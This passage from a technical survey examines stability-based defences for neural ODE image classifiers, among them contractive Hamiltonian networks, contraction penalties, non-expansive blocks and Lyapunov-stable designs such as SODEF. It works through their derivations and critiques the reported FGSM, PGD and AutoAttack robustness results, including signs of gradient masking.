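If the output layer uses only $z$, the model behaves exactly like the original neural ODE, even though the full system is Hamiltonian and conserves its energy.

With $f(z)=-z$, a gap in $z$ shrinks to 5 per cent of its size by time 3, while a gap in $p$ grows 20-fold. The output layer discards $p$, so this growth never affects the answer. If the input layer always sets $p$ to zero, an attacker can't create a gap in $p$ at all. The map from the input to the final $z$, which the classifier uses, is then a contraction, even though the full flow can't contract. With $f(z)=z$, the same construction amplifies every change to the input 20-fold.

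A trained network could in principle learn either behaviour. In *Universal Approximation Property of Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks*, Zakwan, d'Angelo and Ferrari-Trecate (2023) study semi-implicit Euler layers whose initial state has the input in one half and zeros in the other. They prove that, with enough layers, the final value of the second half can approximate any continuous function of the input on a bounded region as closely as desired. This includes constant functions, whose output is unaffected by any perturbation, and functions that amplify perturbations enormously.

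The number of layers needed may be impractical. For inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, their error bound is proportional to $2^{n/2}/\sqrt N$ for $n$ inputs and $N$ layers, and for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image the factor $2^{n/2}$ is about $10^{118}$. But even small networks can use extra coordinates. Galimberti and colleagues added two zeros to each point in their two-dimensional classification tests, which let the flow expand in directions that need not affect the class scores. How much a perturbation grows in the full state can then differ greatly from how much it changes the class scores, and an attacker exploits the change in the scores.

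## What changes when the model also loses energy?

A Hamiltonian flow without damping can't shrink every small change to its starting state, because the singular values of its Jacobian come in reciprocal pairs. Damping removes that restriction, but losing energy doesn't by itself bring trajectories together. For example, a landscape with friction might have valleys at $q=1$ and $q=-1$ and a ridge between them. Two balls released at rest at $q=0.001$ and $q=-0.001$ both lose energy, but they roll into opposite valleys and stop 2 units apart, a thousand times their initial distance. Zakwan and colleagues worked out what kind of energy function and how much damping a classifier needs for the distance between any two trajectories to shrink.

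### An energy shaped like a bowl

Their contractive Hamiltonian neural ODE has the form

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt}=(J-\gamma I)\,\nabla H(\xi,t),$$

$$H(\xi,t)=\sum_i\tilde\sigma\big([K(t)\xi+b(t)]_i\big)+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top\big(L(t)^\top L(t)+\kappa I\big)\xi .$$

The weights $K$, $b$ and $L$ are trainable, $\kappa$ is a small positive constant, and $\gamma$ sets the damping. The function $\tilde\sigma$ is the antiderivative of the activation function, which for tanh is $\log\cosh$ and curves upward everywhere. Keeping only the sum and setting $\gamma=0$ gives the undamped classifiers of Galimberti and colleagues. The quadratic term adds upward curvature in every direction, so at each moment the energy has a single lowest point and the two-valley problem can't arise.

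The steepness of the bowl varies with direction and state. If the slope of the activation function never exceeds $s$ (for tanh, $s=1$), all curvatures lie between

$$c_1=\min_t\lambda_{\min}(L^\top L)+\kappa\quad\text{and}\quad c_2=\max_t\big[\lambda_{\max}(L^\top L)+s\,\lambda_{\max}(K^\top K)\big]+\kappa,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues.

The damping term $-\gamma\nabla H$ acts on both position and momentum, whereas mechanical friction acts only on momentum. On a spring with $k=m=1$, friction does not at first change the distance between two trajectories that differ only in position, so the logarithmic norm is zero. With $-\gamma\nabla H$, the distance between any two trajectories starts to shrink immediately. This damping suits a classifier, whose coordinates have no physical meaning, but it would produce the wrong motion in a model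 of a real pendulum.

### How much damping is enough

Zakwan and colleagues prove that the model is contractive if

$$\gamma\ge\|J\|\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2+\epsilon}{1-\alpha^2-\epsilon}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{c_2-c_1}{c_2+c_1},$$

for some $\epsilon>0$ that keeps the denominator positive. Here $\|J\|$ is the largest factor by which $J$ lengthens a vector.

Their proof uses a matrix inequality, but a shorter calculation leads to the same threshold. Let $v$ be the gap between two trajectories. The difference between their energy gradients is $Sv$, where the matrix $S$ averages the second derivatives of $H$ between the two states, so its eigenvalues also lie between $c_1$ and $c_2$. Split it into $S=\beta I+X$, with $\beta=(c_1+c_2)/2$ and $\|X\|\le(c_2-c_1)/2$. Because $J$ is skew-symmetric, $v^\top Jv=0$, and

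$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|v\|^2=-\gamma\beta\|v\|^2+v^\top(J-\gamma I)Xv\le\Big(-\gamma\beta+\tfrac{c_2-c_1}{2}\sqrt{\gamma^2+\|J\|^2}\Big)\|v\|^2 .$$

Damping with the average curvature shrinks the gap, while the uneven part of the curvature can stretch it. The bracket is negative exactly when

$$\gamma>\frac{c_2-c_1}{2\sqrt{c_1c_2}}\,\|J\| .$$

As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the published condition reduces to the same formula, though the paper doesn't work out this limit. With $\|J\|=1$, the damping must exceed 0.58 for an energy with $c_1=1$ and $c_2=3$, and 25 for one with $c_1=0.0004$ (the value of $\kappa$ in the paper's image experiments) and $c_2=1$. In two dimensions the threshold is exact, so if the curvatures are $c_1$ and $c_2$ and the damping is any weaker, some gap grows at first.

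The calculation uses only the curvature bounds, which hold at every moment, so it also covers weights that change from layer to layer. It does not require the energy to fall along the trajectory. The undamped spring that alternates between stiffness 9 and stiffness 1 can amplify a gap 243-fold in five rounds. Its curvatures lie between 1 and 9, so uniform damping above 1.33 would prevent any growth.

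For the sensitivity of the final state to the starting state, Zakwan and colleagues derive

$$\left\|\frac{\partial\xi(T)}{\partial\xi(0)}\right\|\le e^{-\rho T/2}<1,\qquad \rho=\frac{\epsilon\beta(\gamma^2+\|J\|^2)}{\gamma}.$$

One of their theorems gives the contraction rate as $\epsilon$. That can't be right, because halving $H$ halves every velocity, and therefore the contraction rate, but leaves $\epsilon$ unchanged. The rate to use is $\rho/2$.

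A norm bound below one can still be very close to one. A test with points on two circles used an $\epsilon$ of one billionth, which guarantees almost no shrinkage. The measured norms in that 16-layer network ranged from 0.32 to 1 during training, and the network classified 99.1 per cent of the test points correctly. The bound also means that enough damping prevents exploding gradients, which can occur in undamped networks.

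### Does the protection come from the damping or from the Hamiltonian part?

When $J=0$, the model becomes $d\xi/dt=-\gamma\nabla H$, and its state moves straight downhill on the energy surface. By the formula above, any positive damping makes the model contractive, with the gap between any two trajectories shrinking at a rate of at least $\gamma c_1$.

Putting $J$ back can't improve that worst-case rate. If a gap $v$ lies along a direction in which the curvature is $c_1$, then $v^\top JSv=c_1v^\top Jv=0$, so $J$ doesn't affect how fast the gap initially shrinks. For gaps in other directions, $J$ can slow the shrinkage or turn it into growth. The contraction therefore comes entirely from the damping and the bowl-shaped energy, and the Hamiltonian part raises the damping required. Rotation may still help a network separate classes, but the bound doesn't measure this.

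The image experiments seem to require a damping of 25, which leaves little rotation. With the standard $J$ for positions and momenta, $J\nabla H$ is perpendicular to $\nabla H$ and equally long, so the velocity makes an angle of $\arctan(1/\gamma)$ with the direction of steepest descent. This angle is 60 degrees at a damping of 0.58 and 2.3 degrees at a damping of 25. Raising $\kappa$ to 0.1 in an otherwise identical model lowers the required damping from 25 to 1.5, which leaves more of the Hamiltonian motion in place.

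An experiment with $J=0$ would show what the Hamiltonian part contributes in practice. Zakwan and colleagues instead compared their model with an undamped Hamiltonian network and a residual network.

### Accuracy on noisy digits

The three networks each had a convolutional input layer, 4, 8 or 12 middle layers, and a softmax output layer. The two Hamiltonian networks took forward Euler steps of 0.1, while each residual layer added its full correction. Zakwan and colleagues trained the networks on clean MNIST digits and tested them on noisy ones. The noise was either Gaussian, with variances of 0.05 and 0.2 (standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.45), or salt-and-pepper, which turns a share of the pixels black or white. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

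| Layers | Network | Clean | Gaussian, 0.05 | Gaussian, 0.2 | Salt-and-pepper, 20% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Residual | 97.0 | 63.0 | 52.6 | 42.0 |
| 4 | Undamped Hamiltonian | 94.6 | 31.1 | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| 4 | Contractive Hamiltonian | 92.4 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 63.8 |
| 8 | Residual | 97.3 | 33.0 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| 8 | Undamped Hamiltonian | 95.2 | 60.8 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| 8 | Contractive Hamiltonian | 89.0 | 86.3 | 81.9 | 72.2 |
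| 12 | Residual | 96.9 | 39.1 | 34.0 | 29.8 |
| 12 | Undamped Hamiltonian | 95.2 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| 12 | Contractive Hamiltonian | 89.8 | 85.7 | 81.0 | 72.8 |

The contractive network did best under all the noise at every depth, but its clean accuracy was 4.6 to 8.3 points below the residual network's and 2.2 to 6.2 points below the undamped network's.

With 4 and 12 layers, the undamped network did worse than the residual network, but with 8 it did much better. Chance in training could explain this. Zakwan and colleagues averaged their results over ten noisy copies of the test set but mention no repeated training runs. When they later trained an ordinary neural ODE on MNIST from ten random starting points, its accuracy under Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of up to 23 points. So the table gives no reliable ranking of the undamped and residual networks. The contractive network's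 lead is larger and appears at every depth.

These results all concern noise, and the group left attacks to future work. A smaller test comes closer to the worst case. The group trained an ordinary neural ODE and a contractive Hamiltonian one to separate six points in the plane, then measured how far the points could move in any direction without being misclassified. This radius was 0.21 for the ordinary model and 0.7 for the contractive one.

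For images, the sensitivity bound covers only the differential equation, and the input and output layers can undo the shrinkage.

The network also takes Euler steps, which can enlarge a gap that the exact solution would shrink. Suppose the damping is 25 and the curvature in some direction is 1, as in the example above. With a step of 0.1, the damping multiplies a gap in that direction by $1-0.1\times25\times1=-1.5$. The gap changes sign and grows by half, and twelve such steps would enlarge it about 130-fold. The trained network may have avoided this, since its weights may have been smaller and tanh flattens for large inputs. The paper gives no value of $\gamma$ for the image experiments and leaves discretisations that preserve contraction to future work.

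### Contraction through a penalty

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, dropped the Hamiltonian and kept the contraction. Their vector field is $\sigma(Wx+b)$, with a convolution as the matrix $W$. If the slope of the activation function always lies between $m$ and $M$, the model is contractive whenever each diagonal weight satisfies

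$$-2m\,W_{ii}>\rho+M\sum_{j\ne i}\big(|W_{ij}|+|W_{ji}|\big).$$

The diagonal weights pull each coordinate back, and the condition requires this pull to outweigh the influence between coordinates. Every gap then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\rho t/2}$. The paper states $e^{-\rho t}$, which is twice the rate that its proof supports. The activation function in the experiments has slopes between 0.1 and 1, so with $\rho=2$ each diagonal weight must be below $-10-5S$, where $S$ is the sum of the absolute values of the other weights in its row and column.

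Training adds a penalty for violating the condition. Computing the penalty takes only the entries of the convolution filters, which saves a great deal of computation. For eight channels of 28 by 28 pixels, $W$ has 39 million entries and the 3-by-3 filters have 576. If the penalty reached zero, the condition would guarantee contraction at every state. But the constraint is soft, and the paper doesn't report how closely training satisfied it.

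The group trained ten models of each kind and attacked them with FGSM and PGD, using perturbations of up to 0.03 in the maximum norm. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | Gaussian noise, deviation 0.2 | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary neural ODE | 98 | 45 | 42 | 91 | 36 |
| MNIST | With penalty | 98 | 79 | 68 | 95 | 66 |
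| FashionMNIST | Ordinary neural ODE | 88 | 47 | 13 | 62 | 11 |
| FashionMNIST | With penalty | 88 | 72 | 28 | 71 | 26 |

The penalty cost no clean accuracy, in contrast to the 2022 design. The gains under attack also persisted with 5-by-5 and 7-by-7 filters.

It is less clear that contraction caused these gains. The equation runs only to time 0.1, so with $\rho=2$ the condition guarantees only that gaps between trajectories shrink by at least 10 per cent. Zakwan and colleagues also varied $\rho$ from 0.1 to 15, which raises the guaranteed shrinkage from 0.5 to 53 per cent, and found that accuracy under noise and FGSM hardly changed. They conclude that the choice of $\rho$ isn't critical, but if faster contraction made the classifier more robust, accuracy should have risen with $\rho$. The output layer may have compensated for the extra shrinkage. Or the limit on the off-diagonal weights,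 which applies at every value of $\rho$, may account for most of the benefit.

To look for gradient masking, Zakwan and colleagues created adversarial images on the ordinary neural ODE and tested the penalised one on them. With PGD at a budget of 0.03, the penalised model classified 89 per cent of these transferred images correctly, compared with 65 per cent of images from a direct attack. This is reassuring, because if the transferred images had fooled the model more often, its own gradients would have been misleading. But images from one substitute model are a weak test, and a gradient-free attack or a much larger budget would be more likely to expose masking.

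### Networks that cannot expand

*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* includes the numerical solver in the guarantee. Its basic layer is a forward Euler step downhill on a convex function,

$$x\mapsto x-hA^\top\sigma(Ax+b).$$

This is the damped Hamiltonian model with $J=0$, $\gamma=1$ and no quadratic term. If the slope of $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1 and $h\le2/\|A\|^2$, the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. The same reasoning explains the failure in the example with damping 25 and curvature 1, where a downhill step can be at most 0.08.

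Networks made only of such layers are restrictive, so the paper alternates them with layers that may expand, $x\mapsto x+hA^\top\sigma(Ax+b)$. It uses an activation function with slopes of one half and 1, and requires $A$ to be orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths. In the exact equation, the downhill flow shrinks gaps at a rate of at least one half, and the uphill flow enlarges them at a rate of at most 1. The pair is therefore non-expansive if the uphill flow lasts at most half as long as the downhill one. For Euler steps $h_1$ downhill and $h_2$ uphill, the paper derives the condition

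$$(1+h_2)\sqrt{1-h_1+h_1^2}\le1 .$$

A downhill step of 0.5 then allows an uphill step of 0.15. This estimate is cautious, because with an exactly orthogonal matrix the same downhill step multiplies every gap by at most 0.75, which would allow an uphill step of 0.33. After each update, training moves $h_1$ and $h_2$ back into the allowed region if they have left it.

In a two-dimensional test with 100 training runs per design, ten-layer networks built only from contractive flows reached a median accuracy of 97.3 per cent with a median total integration time of 19.8. Networks that alternated contractive and expansive flows reached 98.0 per cent with a total time of 1.8. All the networks had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so allowing some expansion gave similar accuracy with a much shorter integration time under the same bound.

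On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the group attacked 1,024 test images with ten steps of PGD and perturbations of Euclidean norm up to 1. The constrained networks balanced clean and robust accuracy better than an unconstrained residual network or one with a simpler Lipschitz constraint, and the alternating designs did better than the purely non-expansive one. The group acknowledges that all the constrained networks fell short of adversarial training, but they don't need adversarial examples during training.

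The guarantee is weaker for the trained networks than in the derivation because a penalty only encourages the filters to be orthogonal. The layers that add channels were also unconstrained, as was the final layer for CIFAR-100. One can still calculate a bound for the whole network from the norms of these layers. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 1 and the top score leads by 0.3, no change to the input with a Euclidean length below 0.21 can alter the predicted class.

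### Limiting growth without an energy function

Kuehn and Wöhrer penalise growth along the trajectories of the training data. Their loss includes the average of

$$\max\{\lambda_{\max}([0,T_1],x_i),\,\delta\}$$

over the training inputs $x_i$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent from time 0 to $T_1$. The threshold $\delta$, set to 0.05 in their tests, means that training doesn't push the exponent any lower. Because a penalty over the full time of 10 hardly changed the classification, they limited it to the early part of the flow, where their models do most of the work of straightening the curved boundary between the classes.

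In a model with constant weights and $T_1=2$, the ridge of high exponents near the origin disappeared, and the strip of inputs with uncertain predictions widened. The classifier still separated the data. Kuehn and Wöhrer describe this as better adversarial robustness, but an attack succeeds when it moves an input across the decision boundary, even if the model's confidence there is low. A wider strip makes confident errors rarer and may help detect attacks, but it raises robust accuracy only if the boundary moves away from the data. Kuehn and Wöhrer measured neither the boundary's distance from the data nor accuracy under attack.

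The penalty requires a lot of computation because it contains a derivative with respect to the input, which training must differentiate again with respect to the weights. Kuehn and Wöhrer estimate that this computation grows with the square of $T_1$, so stopping at time 2 instead of 10 would reduce it by a factor of 25. They leave tests on images to future work.

De Marinis and colleagues set the permitted growth in advance. For the vector field $\sigma(Ax+b)$, they choose a target $\delta$ for the logarithmic norm and look for the smallest correction $\Delta$ to the weights that meets it:

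$$\min\|\Delta\|_F\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_D\mu_2\big(D(A+\Delta)\big)=\delta .$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\Delta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta$, and $D$ ranges over all slopes the activation function can have. The corrected equation can amplify a gap by at most a factor of $e^{\delta T}$.

The algorithm has two nested loops. The inner loop fixes the size of the correction and adjusts its direction to lower every eigenvalue of the symmetric part that exceeds the target. The outer loop increases the size by Newton's method until no eigenvalue exceeds the target. Both loops run during training. The activation function must have a slope of at least some positive $m$, which may require modifying the function slightly.

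In a linear example, the matrix with rows $(-1,10)$ and $(0,-1)$ has a logarithmic norm of 4. The smallest correction that lowers this to 1 subtracts 1.5 from every entry and has a norm of 3, compared with 10.1 for the original matrix. The correction lowers the bound on growth by time 1 from 54.6 to 2.7, but the true amplification falls from 3.7 to 0.12. Because the bound is loose, lowering it to a target can suppress the motion much more than is needed to keep the actual growth below that target.

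*Ortho-ODE* instead limits how fast the velocity can vary between states, by building the vector field from orthogonal convolutions. This caps the growth of the gap between two solutions at a factor of $e^T$, but doesn't determine whether the gap grows or shrinks. For example, $Q=I$ and $Q=-I$ are both orthogonal, but in the linear equation $dx/dt=Qx$, every gap grows as $e^t$ when $Q=I$ and shrinks as $e^{-t}$ when $Q=-I$. Under attack, the reported scores are at most 3 points higher than those of a plain neural ODE, and some are lower.

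### Gains and costs

No two of these designs faced the same attack on the same network, so their accuracies can't be ranked directly.

| Design | What limits growth | Test | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive Hamiltonian | Damping; guaranteed for the equation but not for Euler steps | Noise on MNIST | 81 to 86% under weaker Gaussian noise, against 33 to 63% for a residual network | 5 to 8 points of clean accuracy |
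| Contraction penalty | Soft limit on filter weights | FGSM and PGD up to 0.03 | 30 points gained on MNIST and 15 on FashionMNIST under PGD at 0.03 | Tuning the penalty; no loss of clean accuracy |
| Non-expansive blocks | Limits on weights and Euler steps | Ten-step Euclidean PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Better than a residual network, worse than adversarial training | Reduced expressiveness |
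| Early exponent suppression | Soft limit along training trajectories | No attack | Wider strip of uncertain predictions | Differentiating twice |
| Smallest weight correction | Bound on the equation's logarithmic norm | Single-step attacks on images | Better robustness than with ordinary training | Repeated eigenvalue calculations |

The contractive Hamiltonian network is the only one of the five built on Hamiltonian form. The contraction penalty needs no conserved quantity or energy function, and it produced the clearest measured gain under attack, but only against small changes. On MNIST, the network trained with it had 66 per cent accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.03. The adversarially trained neural ODE in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* kept 95.4 per cent at a budget of 0.1, more than three times as large. The networks and attacks differed,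 but the wide gap suggests that limiting growth in the equation is a weak substitute for training on adversarial examples. None of these experiments combined a contractive equation with adversarial training, so whether the two work better together remains open.

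## Does a stable resting state for each class protect a classifier?

Contraction pulls all trajectories together, including those of inputs from different classes. To keep the attraction without mixing the classes, a designer can give each class its own resting state. A picture of a cat with a few altered pixels then starts at a slightly different point from the original, and the flow carries it to the resting state for cats only if that point is in the region where trajectories lead to that state. The best-known design of this kind was less robust to later attacks than its designers had reported.

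### Falling energies and basins of attraction

A resting state, or equilibrium, is a state at which the vector field is zero. It is Lyapunov stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states whose trajectories converge to it.

The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and falling along every nearby trajectory. It works like the height of a ball that rolls into a hollow and never climbs. Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Neural Flows*, build such a function into the model. A neural network computes an energy $\mathcal E$, and the state moves straight downhill:

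$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\nabla\mathcal E(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\mathcal E}{dt}=-\|\nabla\mathcal E\|^2\le0 .$$

The model's energy structure is a hard constraint. Each isolated minimum of the energy has a basin of starting states that flow to it, and almost every starting state lies in one of these basins. Variants of the model add a Hamiltonian part or give the state momentum with friction.

The construction does not guarantee that each class has one minimum or that the basins are wide. In the earlier equation $dx/dt=x-x^3$, the energy has minima at 1 and −1. States that start at 0.9 and 0.1 both end at 1, but to send them to −1 instead, an attacker must shift the first by more than 0.9 and the second by only a little more than 0.1. Both states approach the same equilibrium, whose eigenvalue of −2 determines how fast nearby states return but not how far away the edge of the basin is.

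Massaroli and colleagues also let the energy depend on the original input $u$. Each input then has its own energy landscape, so trajectories can cross, and the model can learn the function $y=-u$, which an ordinary one-dimensional neural ODE can't represent. But an attacker who changes $u$ changes both the landscape and the starting point, and the stability proof covers only a fixed $u$. The group tested the models on this function and on two-dimensional points arranged in crescents and spirals, but ran no attacks, so there was no robust accuracy to check for gradient masking.

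### The conditions in SODEF

SODEF, the defence from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, places a neural ODE between a feature extractor and a final layer that computes the class scores. The extractor turns an image into a starting state $z$. Training aims for a vector field $f$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|f(z)\|<\epsilon,\qquad \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_i}\right]<0,\qquad \mathbb E\left[\left|\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_i}\right|-\sum_{j\ne i}\left|\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\right|\right]>0$$

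for every coordinate $i$, where $\mathbb E$ is the average over the inputs. The bound on $\|f(z)\|$ keeps the features of clean images almost at rest. The conditions on the derivatives make each coordinate pull itself back more strongly than the other coordinates push it. If a Jacobian satisfies them exactly, all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, because each eigenvalue lies no further from some diagonal entry than the summed sizes of the other entries in that row. Checking the entries is much cheaper than computing the eigenvalues of a large matrix.

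Zakwan and colleagues used a similar condition for contraction, but theirs applies to every state. SODEF's applies only at the features of the data, which allows several equilibria. SODEF's condition is also a soft constraint, and its penalties sum over all coordinates, so a strong pull in one coordinate can offset a violation in another. The penalties do seem to have worked at the starting states, where Kang, Song and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues in the paper's supplement. All of SODEF's had negative real parts, while many of an ordinary neural ODE's had positive ones.

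The conditions do little to ensure that the attraction is strong. To prove that the conditions can be met, Kang and colleagues use the field $f(z)=-\beta(z-z_l)$ around a centre $z_l$ for each class $l$, and choose $\beta$ small enough to satisfy the bound on $\|f(z)\|$. If the features lie at a distance of 1 from their centre and $\epsilon=0.01$, then $\beta$ must be below 0.01. By time 5, the final time in most of the experiments, a perturbation has then shrunk by less than 5 per cent.

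A class has many different clean features, and it is difficult to keep all of them nearly still while making perturbed features move toward them, as SODEF requires. The SODEF paper proves that no continuous vector field can make every point of an open region a stable equilibrium. Such a field would be zero throughout the region, so its derivatives would also be zero and no point would attract its neighbors.

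### How much the final layer contributes

Two equilibria that lie close together have small basins. SODEF therefore fixes the final layer before training, with one unit vector per class and the vectors as far apart as possible. If $k$ unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$ have pairwise inner products of at most $a$, then

$$0\le\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2\le k+k(k-1)\,a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a\ge-\frac1{k-1}.$$

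For ten classes the best possible value is $-1/9$, an angle of about 96 degrees, which is only slightly wider than a right angle.

In the supplement, Kang and colleagues tested a simplified model, with the equation $dz/dt=-CC^\top z$, on CIFAR-10, where $C$ is a trainable matrix. Attacking each network directly with 20 steps of PGD gave the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Middle block | Final layer | Clean | PGD |
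|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trainable | 93.6 | 2.6 |
| None | Fixed | 91.5 | 20.5 |
| Stable linear equation | Trainable | 91.3 | 5.6 |
| Stable linear equation | Fixed | 91.5 | 29.2 |

Fixing the final layer added 18 to 24 points, and the stable equation added 3 to 9. A random final layer with perpendicular vectors reached 24.7 per cent, almost as good as the designed one.

If $C$ has full rank, this equation has only one equilibrium, at zero, so even the smaller gain can't come from separate resting states. The solution of a linear equation is a matrix times the starting state, so the block and the final layer together amount to a single linear layer. The experiment compares ways of restricting that layer. The restrictions may well help, but the experiment doesn't test whether a perturbed image flows back to its class.

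### SODEF under attack

The full, nonlinear SODEF looked strong at first. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that it kept 45.3 per cent accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, against 1.6 per cent for an ordinary neural ODE. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1, the figures were 55.6 and 3.2 per cent. The attack took 20 steps of size 0.1, so each step on CIFAR-10 was as large as the whole budget, which is too coarse for a careful search. The CIFAR-10 budget also seems to refer to normalised pixel values, which would make it about 5/255 on the usual scale.

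When Kang and colleagues instead made the adversarial images on a residual network without an ODE and showed them to SODEF, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.6 to 34 per cent. This is a sign of gradient masking, which they mention as a possible cause. When they repeated the test in the supplement, the direct attack was more effective, reducing accuracy to 29.2 per cent, compared with 43.9 and 51.3 per cent for images from two substitute networks. They concluded that the ODE block does not mask gradients. But they ran this second test on the simplified linear model, so it doesn't rule out masking in the nonlinear one.

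Their results for different final times are the strongest evidence of masking. The table gives SODEF's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under AutoAttack and three of its four component attacks, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5. APGD is a self-adjusting version of PGD, FAB searches for the decision boundary, and Square uses no gradients.

| Final time | Clean | APGD | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
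|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1 | 3.5 | 27.0 | 74.0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 95.0 | 12.6 | 95.0 | 80.6 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 94.9 | 73.1 | 94.9 | 81.3 | 24.2 |
| 8 | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 95.0 | 85.6 | 82.8 |

Kang and colleagues take the rise in the last column as support for the theory, since a longer time gives the flow more chance to remove the perturbation. But at time 6, FAB had stopped working: it did not lower accuracy at all, although the combined attack fooled the model on almost every image. Between times 6 and 8, accuracy rose by 80 points under APGD but by only 0.3 under Square. If the model had really become so much harder to fool, it should have resisted Square better too. From time 8 on, Square, which doesn't use gradients, was the most effective of the four attacks.

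The other attacks may have failed because the gradients shrank along with the perturbations. Testing the model at time 10 on the images that fooled it at time 6 would be a simple check, but Kang and colleagues don't report one.

The same pattern appears when SODEF is added to a network trained adversarially with TRADES. With a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, SODEF raised accuracy from 54.2 to 82.9 per cent under FAB and from 56.1 to 70.9 per cent under APGD, but only from 59.1 to 62.2 per cent under Square. This fits the re-test by Croce and colleagues, in which the combination did slightly worse than the TRADES network alone.

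### A stable system that loses the class

Even a perfectly stable equation can make a classifier easier to fool. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, give an example with two rates of decay:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=-x_1,\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=-5x_2 .$$

Every trajectory converges to the origin, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The distance between any two trajectories also shrinks from the start, so the system is contractive. Suppose the class depends on $x_2$ and an input of class 1 starts at $(0,1)$. An attacker shifts it to $(-0.01,1)$. By time 2, the shift has shrunk to 0.00135, but $x_2$ has shrunk to 0.000045. The perturbation was a hundredth of the size of the signal, $x_2$, at the start and is now 30 times its size.

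Suppose a linear classifier chooses class 1 when $0.1x_1+x_2$ is positive. The shifted input's score is 0.999 at time 0, which is correct, but about −0.00009 at time 2, which is wrong. Zhao and colleagues claim that any linear classifier fails in this way if the system runs long enough. The one exception is the classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$, and adding even a tiny weight on $x_1$ makes it fail too.

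The certified radius from the Lipschitz constant explains what went wrong. It is proportional to the lead of the correct class divided by the largest amplification. Here the lead falls as $e^{-5t}$ and the amplification only as $e^{-t}$, so the radius shrinks as $e^{-4t}$. A proof of stability doesn't rule this out because it concerns only the amplification.

Zhao and colleagues note that SODEF needs its separating final layer because all the classes could otherwise share one equilibrium. Separate equilibria solve only part of the problem. Stability protects an input if the basins of attraction also match the classes and the attacker can't push the starting state out of the right basin. If the system runs long enough, the edges of the basins become the decision boundary, and robustness depends on how far the data lie from those edges.

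### Guarding a region

A designer can also choose a region for each class and train the flow so that no trajectory leaves it. Control theorists call such a region forward invariant. The region can be the set of states where a Lyapunov function $V$ is below some level $c$. If $V$ is falling at every point where $V=c$, no trajectory can leave, because $V$ would have to rise through $c$ on the way out.

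Forward invariance can lead to a certificate of robustness. If every image within the attacker's budget starts inside the region for its class, and the output layer gives the correct answer everywhere in that region, then no attack within the budget can succeed, regardless of the gradients. The proof requires a bound on how far an attack can move the starting state through the feature extractor, and the condition on $V$ must hold at every point of the region's boundary.

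Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, describe two methods from 2022 that work with chosen regions. LyaNet turns a Lyapunov condition into a training loss, which makes it a soft constraint. FI-ODE, named after forward invariance, imposes its condition on regions defined by a Lyapunov function that the designer picks in advance. Both methods sample states from the region during training. Samples don't prove that the condition holds at the states between them, so a certificate also needs a bound on how quickly the rate of change of $V$ can vary from one state to the next. The number of samples this takes grows steeply with the dimension, and a grid with ten points along each of ten axes has ten billion points.

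Luo and colleagues object that a region fixed in advance may not fit the data. If it is too large, the training constrains states that no image reaches, and if it is too small, it leaves out vulnerable states. They similarly object that SODEF is designed to return a perturbed image to its own clean feature, although reaching any part of the right class's basin would be enough.

### A single resting state for all images

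In *Structure-Preserving Physics-Informed Neural Networks With Energy or Lyapunov Structure* (2024), Chu, Miyatake and colleagues apply physics-informed neural networks to image recognition. Such a network learns to output the solution of a differential equation directly, and a penalty measures how far its output is from satisfying the equation. The researchers treat a shrunken image as the starting state of an unknown equation, learn the equation's coefficients along with the network, and read the class from the state at time 1.

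They enforce stability by projection. Let $F$ be the learned velocity and $V$ a learned Lyapunov function. The corrected velocity is

$$\tilde F=F-\nabla V\,\frac{\max\{0,\;\nabla V^\top F+cV\}}{\|\nabla V\|^2}.$$

If $V$ already falls at a rate of at least $cV$, the correction is zero. Otherwise, it shifts the velocity downhill on $V$ just enough to reach that rate. The projection is a hard constraint on the velocity, but the network doesn't compute its output by integrating that velocity. Only a penalty ties the output to the learned equation, so the guarantee does not fully apply to the classifier.

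The function $V$ is convex and has its only minimum at zero, so when $c$ is positive, every solution of the corrected equation decays toward zero, whatever its class. The same thing happens in the example of Zhao and colleagues. The classifier can still work because it stops at time 1, but the stability condition does not help keep the classes apart.

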